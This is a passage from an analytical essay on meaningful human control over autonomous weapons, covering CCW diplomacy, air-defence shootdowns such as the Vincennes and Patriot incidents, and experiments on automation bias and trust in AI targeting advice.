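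Another version spreads human control over the whole life of a weapon. The chair of the expert group identified four stages at which people and machines interact: research and development, testing and legal review, deployment and command, and use, including the power to abort. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, turned this approach into practical measures. Armed forces can restrict the weapon itself, for example by limiting its targets, area and operating time. They can control the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also let a person supervise the weapon and intervene. Whatever the combination, the user must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in a given attack.

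This version fits the Patriot accidents well, since many of the decisions that led to them were made years before 2003. Its weakness is that people at each stage may rely on someone else to provide the control. Patriot's developers left a known fault in the software, its trainers did not teach crews about the fault, and the crews trusted the computer.

The United States rejected the word "control" and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its Directive 3000.09. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) gave two reasons for distinguishing control from judgment. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex, exercising hardly any judgment. A machine can also take control from a person and still carry out that person's intention. The paper's example was a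 device that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

Article 36 would agree with the first point, which is close to its own remark about pressing a button. The aircraft example is less convincing, because designers can safely assume that no pilot wants to crash but cannot know in advance whether a captain would want to fire at an unidentified aircraft. The United States also objected that people interpret "human control" in too many ways, but it called its own word "appropriate" flexible and said the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the situation and even the function.

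### A ship's gun in automatic mode

Suppose a warship carries a close-in gun like the Phalanx, and its radar detects a missile six kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 20 seconds. In automatic mode, the gun fires at anything whose speed and course fall within set limits. The table shows how the three versions apply to this gun in different situations.

| Situation | Control over each attack | Control spread over design and use | Human judgment |
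|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic for ten minutes on the open sea, during a missile attack | Sufficient if switching the gun on counts as starting the attack | Sufficient if the gun is well tested and a sailor can stop it | Sufficient |
| Automatic all night under a busy air route | Insufficient, because new contacts need fresh consideration | Depends on the gun's limits and on measures to protect aircraft | Depends on how the captain assesses the risk to civilians |
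| A sailor approves each shot but always accepts the computer's advice | Insufficient | Insufficient at the last stage, though earlier stages may compensate | Very little by the sailor, though the captain may have exercised some earlier |

Whether the gun meets the requirement depends on what counts as an attack. If a sailor must take a positive action each time the gun engages something, automatic mode is unacceptable even on the open sea, and the ship has 20 seconds to detect the missile, decide and fire. If switching the gun on starts one long attack, the requirement is easy to meet. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) suggested instead that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all. Article 36 left this question open in 2013. It noted that people defended such guns as lawful because operators understood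 the sensors and controlled where and for how long the guns were on, but it complained that British doctrine did not say how to set those limits.

In 2019 the United States discussed a similar case, a system that protects a vehicle or position by shooting down incoming projectiles. The commander who activates it does not know which projectile it will hit, just as a commander who lays anti-tank mines does not know which tank will set one off. In the American view, using such a system can be lawful if it is reliable and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Useful precautions include monitoring the system, using rounds that destroy themselves in flight, and warning civil aircraft. Warnings can fail, however. The crew of the Vincennes sent several on the civil distress frequency, but the airliner's pilots were probably not listening.

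Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest requiring a high level of human control by default and letting states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Defences against incoming projectiles would be obvious candidates. They mention Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, whose autonomy nobody had challenged in international forums. The Red Cross was more cautious about weapons aimed at objects. In an extract from its ethics paper, published by the Arms Control Association, it suggested that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons directed at people, and might also limit those directed at objects, depending on the danger to human life. Even missile defences can pose that danger, because a gun meant to hit only missiles may hit an aircraft with people in it.

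### What the main states wanted

The United States opposed a new treaty throughout. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) argued that the law of war already provided a suitable framework because its duties apply to people, not machines. On this view, a weapon does not have to work out whether its target is lawful, as long as people can use the weapon lawfully. In 2018 the United States added that any detailed standard might soon be obsolete, so governments should exchange good practice instead.

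The United States also argued that automation could protect civilians. Its *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) listed five ways. Weapons could destroy or disable themselves once they had served their purpose. Software could help commanders notice civilians, and could predict an attack's effects more accurately. Automatic targeting could make weapons more precise. Robots and automatic defences could also reduce the need to shoot back at once in self-defence, when soldiers have little time to check for civilians.

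These five benefits are plausible, but the United States gave no casualty figures for any of them, and most of its examples do not involve a weapon that chooses its own target. One example was the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. That is good evidence for precision, and fewer bombs probably mean fewer dead civilians, but the aircrew chose the bridge and the laser only helped the bombs hit it. A land-based version of the Phalanx is a better example of autonomy, since it shoots down rockets and mortar shells automatically and so gives commanders time for a considered response. But picking out a mortar shell in the air is much easier than telling a fighter from a civilian in a town.

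In a position paper for the 2016 review conference, China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. In April 2018 it said that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. It defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn and extend their own abilities. A gun that a sailor can switch off would not qualify. Like the laser protocol, such a ban would be very narrow, so China could support it without giving up much that it was likely to build.

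Russia rejected a new treaty. In a working paper of November 2017, it complained that there were no functioning examples of the weapons to discuss and maintained that existing law was sufficient. It acknowledged that states had sometimes banned weapons in advance, but thought this a poor argument for banning autonomous weapons because they were a much broader and less well understood class.

Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban at the first meeting in 2014. By the end of 2019 about thirty states were calling for one, roughly a sixth of the world's total. Finnemore and Sikkink consider a third of states the usual minimum for a tipping point. Neither the United States nor Russia was calling for a ban. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to secure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, but the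 CCW's consensus rule allowed any member to block the negotiations.

### Accidents in the Geneva papers

The United States named only one set of weapon accidents in its four papers, the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft. It wrote in August 2018 that studies of these and other accidents had produced the "key insight" that failures often result from operator error, and that better training and adherence to established procedures could prevent them. It said this was why Directive 3000.09 requires training, doctrine and procedures. It also said the Pentagon had issued the directive after a working group considered past uses of autonomy, "including lessons learned".

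This is the clearest evidence that the Patriot accidents helped shape the directive. Without it, their influence would be only a plausible guess from the directive's contents. The evidence is not conclusive, because American officials wrote the paper six years later, when they were defending the directive abroad, and may have picked the accidents afterwards as a suitable example. They also cited the accidents as a guide to using autonomous weapons well rather than as a reason to limit them.

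The American lesson left out much of what investigators had found. The British inquiry had faulted the computer's broad criteria, and Hawley thought that the soldiers had done what the army trained them to do. If the established procedure is to trust the computer, following that procedure more closely will not prevent the computer's mistakes. The same American paper listed Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis among the defences for which less human involvement might be more appropriate. It did not mention what had happened aboard the Vincennes, the best-known ship with Aegis.

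In 2019 the United States proposed a better test for when to rely on a computer's assessment. The answer depends on how often the system mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the operator gives to other information, and how urgent the decision is. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not have applied such a test properly, because they had about a minute and nobody had taught them how often the computer misclassified tracks.

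The 2017 American paper mentioned friendly fire only in general terms, as something that more capable weapons could reduce. It also said that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war, even if they kill civilians, and that commanders must be judged on what they knew at the time. Admirals Fogarty and Crowe had defended the captain of the Vincennes in much the same way. Supporters of a treaty could reply that if nobody broke the law when 290 people died, the law needs additional rules.

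UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from other disasters. It cited the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the loss of two American space shuttles and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. The paper relied on normal accident theory, which treats such disasters as inevitable. At Three Mile Island, the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant worked.

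UNIDIR doubted that a person in the loop would solve this problem. Automation often gives operators more to do, because they must understand both what the machine is doing and what is happening around it. A human backup can also complicate the system and encourage people to take risks. Systems that learn from data add to the problem, because even their operators do not fully understand what the systems have learned. Google had tested its self-driving cars over more than two million kilometres of road and still wanted more tests, and UNIDIR found it hard to imagine comparable testing for weapons.

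The Patriot accidents would have illustrated UNIDIR's argument better than a power station did. The F/A-18 was lost when a false track, an automatic setting and an order to ready the launchers combined within moments to fire a missile that nobody had meant to fire. UNIDIR did not mention this case or the Vincennes. It suggested that states could ban autonomous weapons as a precaution until they had agreed on safety standards, though it thought the prospects "dim". It also suggested that they could develop technical standards and testing procedures, or at least discuss accidents in their talks. The United States had used accidents to argue for better training, but for UNIDIR they raised the question of whether training, design and supervision could ever be enough.

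The Vincennes does not appear in Article 36's 2013 paper, UNIDIR's 2016 paper on accidents or any of the four American papers, and only one of these six cites the Patriot shootdowns. Six papers are too few to show how rare such citations were. Governments and organisations submitted many other papers and made hundreds of statements between 2014 and 2019, and Russia, China, the Red Cross or supporters of a ban may have cited these cases. But UNIDIR's account suggests that accidents were a marginal subject until 2016. UNIDIR found that the talks had mostly concerned who would be legally responsible for a machine's attacks, though a few experts alluded to unintended risks in April 2016. That month, in *Unintentional risks*, a presentation for UNIDIR, Borrie (2016) was still asking whether meaningful human control had a safety dimension.

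### The eleven guiding principles

The expert group drafted ten principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in August 2019, at a session that ended at 3:08 a.m. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, called the content of the session's report disappointing. The CCW's members adopted the principles at their annual meeting in November, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2019) includes them as an annex.

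The guiding principles confirm that international humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones. People must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. States must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command and control. Under the principle added in 2019, the interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with the law. Other principles call for legal reviews of new weapons and for risk assessments during design, testing and deployment. These assessments cover the risk of accidents, though the text names no specific accident. Under another principle, states should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law, which was a central argument of the United States.

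These points settled less than the supporters of human control had hoped, because responsibility determines who must answer for an attack afterwards, not whether anyone can prevent a wrong one. A navy that leaves its gun in automatic mode all night under an air route can accept the principle of human responsibility, since the captain will answer for whatever the gun hits, and so can a government that would forbid the practice. Boulanin and colleagues saw an emerging consensus that autonomy cannot be unlimited, while Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote that consensus went no further than the principle of human responsibility. The two views are compatible, since states can agree that there is a limit without agreeing where it lies.

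The experts concluded in 2019 that they needed to clarify the type and degree of interaction between people and machines, "including elements of control and judgement". This wording included both sides' preferred terms. The principles also left open what counts as an autonomous weapon, whether to ban any, and whether to negotiate a treaty.

The eleven principles are not binding, and governments soon gave them different meanings. Article 36 (2019) noted that France and Germany, through the Alliance for Multilateralism, had presented them as part of a political declaration. Because a declaration was one of the four results the experts had compared in March, this made the principles look like an outcome of the talks. Supporters of a treaty wanted them to be a starting point.

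## The argument that air defence practice already sets the norm, 2018 to 2023

While diplomats in Geneva discussed how much control people should keep over weapons, armed forces had been deciding this in practice for decades as they bought, tested and used air defence systems. In 2018 the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that such routines can create norms without public debate. Bode and Tom Watts then studied air defence and concluded in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that crews sometimes have so little time and information that their control is meaningless, and that states have tacitly accepted this. If they are right, a norm about autonomous weapons already exists, and it requires much less human control than campaigners want.

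### From what works to what is acceptable

Bode and Huelss think that most research on norms looks only at norms that people debate in public. They call these fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, such as respect for human rights. Procedural norms concern what suits an organisation's purposes. In an army, these include efficiency, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy.

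In an earlier scheme by the political scientist Antje Wiener, standard procedures put general norms into effect and attract the least ethical dispute. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can also determine what general norms mean. The lack of dispute may then make the procedures more powerful. For example, the law of armed conflict requires a navy to take precautions to spare civilians. Under the American navy's 1991 manual, sailors were to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct identification reply. A sailor with only seconds to decide will follow the manual, which then determines how much precaution the sailor takes to spare an airliner.

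According to the theory, an armed force gives a weapon more autonomy because this works better. Software can handle more information than a person can, reacts faster, and does not need a radio link that an enemy could jam. The new way of working becomes routine, and soldiers learn it as the proper way to do the job. Other armed forces follow because they do not want to fall behind. Eventually the public may accept the practice too, because what is efficient can also seem right. Bode and Huelss give the example of armed drones, which were popular because they protect a country's own soldiers. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets that threatened the United States. Governments that later negotiate a rule would have to displace a practice that already seems normal.

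Bode and Huelss do not claim that this process creates customary law. They concede that only a few states use the most advanced weapons, and that these states do not act from a belief that the law requires or permits what they do. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), they therefore distinguish a legal order, made up of rules, from a wider normative order that includes regular practices nobody has codified or formally agreed. In a 2023 article on technological practices, Bode similarly counted legal norms as only one kind of norm.

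Bode and Huelss again use drones as a leading example in the book, arguing that drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states. But they also describe how states justified these attacks with new readings of the law on the use of force, which is public argument even if it produced no treaty. Air defence is a better test of whether a norm can form without argument, because governments have seldom had to justify how they use it.

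Bode and Huelss acknowledge that armed forces may resist autonomy because they are built around control, and that the American military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. But they expected that once one state introduced autonomy, its advantages would put pressure on every other state to follow. Routines can also shift towards human control, as when American forces restricted automatic fire after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical and argue that they led to no fundamental reassessment of automation.

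### A catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven defend a ship or base at close range, eleven protect a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. The United States or Russia developed 12 of the 28. Each entry describes the system's history, users, range, targets, upgrades and automatic functions. Bode and Watts included the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome because campaigners had called them unproblematic. They also included systems of the types that had shot down airliners.

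In the Second World War, naval gunners still followed enemy aircraft by hand, even when a gunsight corrected their aim. Bode and Watts think human control weakened when supersonic aircraft and better missiles left crews less time. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles, which made navies especially anxious about their reaction times. Between 1978 and 1980 the French Crotale, the Soviet AK-630M and the American Phalanx all entered service. The sinking of the Eilat seems to have encouraged navies to automate, though it was probably only one reason among several. The Vincennes shootdown did not discourage automation to a comparable degree.

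The catalogue uses only open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' factsheets, think tank reports and news articles. Manufacturers may exaggerate what a weapon can do, and neither they nor governments are likely to publish failed tests. In these sources, "autonomous" may mean that a weapon chooses targets, or only that a battery can work without the rest of the air defence network. Some systems have no entry because there was too little information. Bode and Watts therefore describe the entries as indicative rather than definite.

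The most serious gap for a theory about practice is that rules of engagement are mostly secret. Bode and Watts admit that a system may have an automatic mode that its crew does not use, so the catalogue can show what armed forces have bought but not how they normally use it.

### What a reaction time of six seconds means

In automatic mode, several of the close-range systems, including the Crotale, the Dutch Goalkeeper, the British Rapier and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The Russian S-400, which has a much longer range, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. One operator checking all 36 in ten seconds would have less than a third of a second for each.

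In automatic mode, a reaction time of six seconds leaves the supervisor at most six seconds to notice a mistake and stop the weapon. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time. The six-second figure supports the claim by Bode and Watts that nobody can deliberate properly about an unexpected target when such a system fires as fast as it can. It does not show how long crews usually have, because they can take longer if they fire manually, although the missile then gets closer and they have fewer chances to hit it.

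They also argue that time pressure reduces the difference between approving an attack and vetoing one, much as Hawley had said of poorly trained Patriot crews. The difference still matters when a crew is confused, because an approval requirement makes holding fire the default.

Bode and Watts also claim that successive upgrades have reduced human control. The evidence for this trend is weaker, because reaction times and target numbers do not measure what operators do. One upgrade in the catalogue, to the Crotale, suggests the opposite. The manufacturer says that an infrared camera now lets the crew see whether a contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which they could not tell from radar.

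### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

To learn more about crews, Bode and Watts examined five failures that had left a fuller public record. These were the Vincennes shootdown, the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and the shootdowns of an airliner over Ukraine and another over Iran.

On 17 July 2014 a missile from a Buk, a Soviet-designed air defence system, destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. An international team led by the Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon. Investigators found that it had come from Russia and that its crew had fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denied any involvement.

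A Buk battery normally has a vehicle with a large radar, a command vehicle and one or more launchers. This launcher seems to have been working alone in a field near the town of Snizhne. Its crew probably had no link to civil air traffic control. They had to judge for themselves whether an unidentified aircraft was civil or military, because the Buk's friend-or-foe query did not distinguish between the two. Steve Zaloga, an expert on Russian weapons, thought such a crew would know little more than that something was flying at 33,000 feet. More than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down in the region in the previous four weeks, so the crew may have mistaken the airliner for another one. Ukraine had left the airspace open, and all but one of the airlines had kept to their usual routes.

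Bode and Watts could not establish whether the Buk was in automatic mode. They quote Zaloga's remark that everything is automatic after the launch starts, but this describes how the missile reaches its target and does not show that a computer chose the airliner. A poorly informed crew, cut off from the rest of its battery, explains the mistake at least as well as automation does.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

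On 8 January 2020 the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system, fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had attacked bases in Iraq housing American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian air defence units were on their highest alert and had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

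The head of Iran's civil aviation organisation first said it was scientifically impossible that a missile had hit the aircraft. On 11 January Iranian leaders admitted the shootdown and blamed human error. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said an operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The operator had tried to ask his superiors for permission but could not get through, because of jamming or heavy network traffic. He reportedly had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. His commanders had an interest in stressing the pressure he was under, and the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civil air corridor should have counted against an attack.

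It is also unclear which mode the Tor was in. Bode and Watts think Hajizadeh's account points to manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer would not have confused them. If so, a person made a mistake that the computer would have avoided. But they also cite a description of the Tor's automatic mode as targeting every object it does not recognise as friendly. If that description is right, the Tor could have attacked an airliner in automatic mode without mistaking it for a missile.

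The table compares the five cases.

| Incident | Who or what started the attack | Time to decide | What the crew lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | A display showing whether the aircraft was climbing |
| British Tornado, 2003 | The crew | About 1 minute | Training on false alarms, and links to headquarters |
| American F/A-18, 2003 | The battery, once its launcher was ready | Almost none | A tactical director who kept the automatic setting in mind |
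| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | The rest of the battery, and civil flight data |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Unknown, possibly the operator | About 10 seconds | Contact with superiors |

Only the F/A-18 was certainly lost to automatic fire, and the crew of the Vincennes had much longer than six seconds. The cases are better evidence that crews lacked information than that machines had taken over their decisions. Bode and Watts anticipate part of this objection, arguing that the label "human error" blames people at the bottom of the chain of command when designers and commanders had given them a job that was almost impossible to do well.

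### Three conditions for meaningful control

Bode and Watts conclude that a person needs three things to exercise meaningful control over an attack:

- an understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses
- a sufficient understanding of the situation
- the ability to question the system's assessment instead of trusting it too much.

Operators should also be able to stop an attack. To question the machine's output, they may need other sources of information, such as separate intelligence about the target. Article 36 had also asked in 2013 for adequate information about each attack, but Bode and Watts put more emphasis on whether the operator understands the machine. They accept that limits on a weapon's design and on where it operates are also important, but consider the relationship between operator and machine decisive.

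The Vincennes crew did not meet the first condition. The identification supervisor apparently did not realise that his transponder device might pick up another aircraft's reply, and the captain did not know that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number. Bode and Watts think this change probably explains the false report of a descent, although Admiral Fogarty's investigation had rejected this explanation.

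The failure on the second condition is clearer. The Vincennes crew were fighting gunboats, did not know the flight was late, and took its silence as hostile. The captain of the USS Sides, who had the same radar data but was not in combat, judged the aircraft harmless, which suggests the situation mattered as much as the equipment.

The third condition fits the Vincennes less well. Aegis had recorded the altitude correctly, so the officers needed to question their colleague's report rather than the computer's output. Bode and Watts recognise this difference and contrast the case with the Patriot crews' excessive trust in their systems. In one passage they mistakenly write that the instruments showed the airliner descending, though elsewhere they correctly describe it as ascending. The condition would cover the Vincennes if it required officers to check reports from people as well as machines.

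### Acceptance or silence

Bode and Watts infer the norm largely from what states do. At least 89 states operate air defence systems, and by one estimate more than 45 have close-range systems on their ships. Specialists have long known that people are bad at supervising automatic machines, yet governments have kept adding automation. Bode and Watts take this to mean that governments have implicitly accepted a minor role for the operator.

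A simpler explanation for the same behaviour is that navies all face fast anti-ship missiles, and each might buy an automatic gun for that reason, whatever the others considered proper. Evidence that a norm had spread would be a navy justifying automatic fire by pointing to what others do, or being criticised for refusing to use it. Bode and Huelss could reply that a shared view of what works is already a procedural norm, but then almost any widespread military habit would count as a norm, and explaining the habit by the norm would be circular.

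Silence is also weak evidence when the facts are secret. Governments have been able to object in Geneva since 2014, but few outsiders know how often crews use automatic mode. Bode and Watts complain that states have not openly acknowledged how little operators can do. The armed forces that use these weapons do know, however, and Bode and Watts point out that a norm may exist only within a particular group. Their argument is more plausible as a claim about air defence forces than about states in general.

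Some of their evidence comes from explicit statements rather than silence. In November 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the British Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a person authorised every release of weapons. He added that people also found nearly all the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as the Phalanx. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Its reasons were that these weapons had tight limits, worked in relatively controlled surroundings, attacked munitions rather than people, and allowed a person to override them.

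Even campaigners for a treaty have stated that they accept these weapons. Their statement is good evidence of a narrow norm, under which a weapon may fire automatically at incoming missiles and shells if someone supervises it and can intervene. They might still object if the supervisor cannot understand what the weapon is doing. It is also hard to attribute this norm to practice alone, because the campaign defended its view in public.

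### Cases chosen because they failed

Bode and Watts chose the five incidents because they were prominent and well documented. They describe the incidents as representative of similar disasters, including the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. That comparison is doubtful. A Soviet fighter pilot shot down the Korean airliner, so the problems of a missile battery's crew cannot explain its loss.

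A set of failures can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often. If crews had no time to question the computer in 1,000 engagements and five ended in disaster, studying those five would reveal the lack of time, but not that the other 995 crews had the same problem and still hit the right target. If the other crews had plenty of time, the five would be exceptions. Records of successful engagements, near misses and decisions to hold fire would help to tell these cases apart, but armed forces rarely publish them. Bode again linked the same five losses to the demands on operators in later work, without adding new cases.

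The argument does not depend entirely on the accident rate. An operator who approves recommendations by reflex has no more control when they are correct than when they are wrong. Bode and Watts add that forces were under great pressure in all five incidents, and that such pressure is normal in war. Their more cautious claim, that control can become meaningless in some situations, is well supported, but their claim that modern air defence characteristically works this way would need evidence from ordinary operations.

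### Limits on targets, places and time

The campaign's reasons for accepting the Phalanx and Iron Dome suggest that air defence may be a special case that supports no conclusions about weapons that search for people or vehicles on land. Bode and Watts reply that limits on a weapon's targets and surroundings can fail, as the five incidents show. The crews of the Vincennes, the Buk and the Tor fired in airspace that was open to airliners, and a Patriot computer misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile because its classification criteria were too broad.

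This reply is good for long-range air defence but weaker for the weapons the campaign had in mind. Aegis, Patriot, Buk and Tor are all designed to shoot down crewed aircraft as well as missiles. None of the five incidents involved Iron Dome or a close-range gun like the Phalanx, so they cannot show whether a supervised weapon that attacks only munitions has the same problems.

Restricting a weapon to attacking munitions also depends on how its crew uses it, because many close-range guns can hit other targets. Some can fire at small boats, and the manufacturer of the Russian AK-630M-2 advertises it for use against troops on shore. Bode and Watts also warn that when a system is left in automatic mode for a long time, its surroundings may change and it may attack many targets before anyone intervenes.

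Bode and Watts want states to make their three conditions legal requirements for every autonomous weapon. They propose no exception for missile defence. The crew of a close-range gun might understand the weapon and the situation well before switching it to automatic mode, but they could not question its assessment of each target within six seconds. A strict reading of the third condition would therefore forbid automatic mode even against a missile about to hit the ship. A looser reading would let the crew question the gun's assessments in advance, when they set its limits, and would permit much of what navies already do.

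## Experiments and surveys on trust in automated weapons, 2016 to 2026

A few accidents, such as the often-cited Patriot shootdowns of 2003, cannot show how common it is for people to trust machines too much, or whether the same soldiers would have trusted a human adviser just as readily. Researchers can test this by giving many people similar advice, telling some that it comes from a machine and others that it comes from a person, and comparing what they do. Results so far are mixed. Some people follow bad advice from a machine, but Israeli soldiers in one large study were warier of a machine than of human intelligence officers.

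### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn cited the Patriot accidents as one reason to study automation bias. They surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive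 testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted only about half of all first answers. If participants hardly ever changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they gave way in up to 46 per cent of disagreements.

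Overall, people switched about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one. One of Horowitz and Kahn's regressions puts the rate of switching 4.5 percentage points higher with an AI adviser, but the comparison group included the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, and this alone would produce a gap of about that size. People switched more often for the AI than for the human when the adviser was still being tested, and less often when it was well tested.

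Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners tend to overrate their understanding. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions, familiarity by how much participants had heard or read about AI, and experience by whether participants had programmed or used certain applications. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after advice from an AI.

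| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures support the prediction about reliance, but they do not measure automation bias directly, because someone who corrects a mistake after good advice also counts as having switched. The figures for the most knowledgeable people are also uncertain, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. In a separate, more informative analysis of people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. Knowing more about AI may therefore have helped them to judge when to follow advice.

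### Advice that nobody can check

People deferred to a machine more often in a study by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people on a simulated drone mission saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had been. A robot gave an opinion that, unknown to them, was random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

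When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent, little better than guessing.

Participants had only their memories to rely on, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Those who deferred had also been less sure of their first answer than those who did not. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado similarly could not tell from the screen whether the missile was real. However, the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as much to a person. Holbrook and colleagues also say they did not intend the task to represent how the military identifies targets.

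### Cadets, soldiers and senior officers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18 per cent for members of the public.

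Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent right, hardly better than chance, so they had more reason to take advice. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the public answered in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools, and most of them were probably not American.

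Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials. They conclude that algorithm aversion, an unjustified reluctance to rely on a machine, was far more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, close to the 516 that the study counts.

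The study cites the Vincennes shootdown as a real case of algorithm aversion, repeating the CSET report's mistaken claim that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian. The crew misreported the airliner's altitude, which is a different mistake from overruling a machine's advice.

Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that the military uses to recommend targets. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was especially clear when the strike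 would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Approval rates do not show whether soldiers can recognise a bad recommendation. They might approve fewer strikes on a machine's advice and still approve the wrong ones. More detail might help them find mistakes or only make the machine more persuasive.

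The most senior participants were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whom Lushenko surveyed in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). He varied the features of hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions and asked how much the officers would trust them. They said they would trust a system more if it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose, left people some control and was under international oversight. The survey did not test what they would do with a contact on a radar screen.

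### A crew with minutes to decide

Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, these experiments can show what changes people's reliance on it. The West Point cadets, for example, changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, whether the adviser was human or machine. This suggests that telling crews how reliable a system is, which nobody did for the Patriot crews, could affect how they use it.

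It is much harder to estimate from these studies how often a real crew would accept a computer's mistake. The main problem is that participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. A Patriot crew sees the computer's classification at the start and may have no earlier opinion to defend, so the experiments may understate automation bias. Timing is less of a problem, since participants in the aircraft task had at most 10 seconds for their first answer, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and the captain of the Vincennes had more than three.

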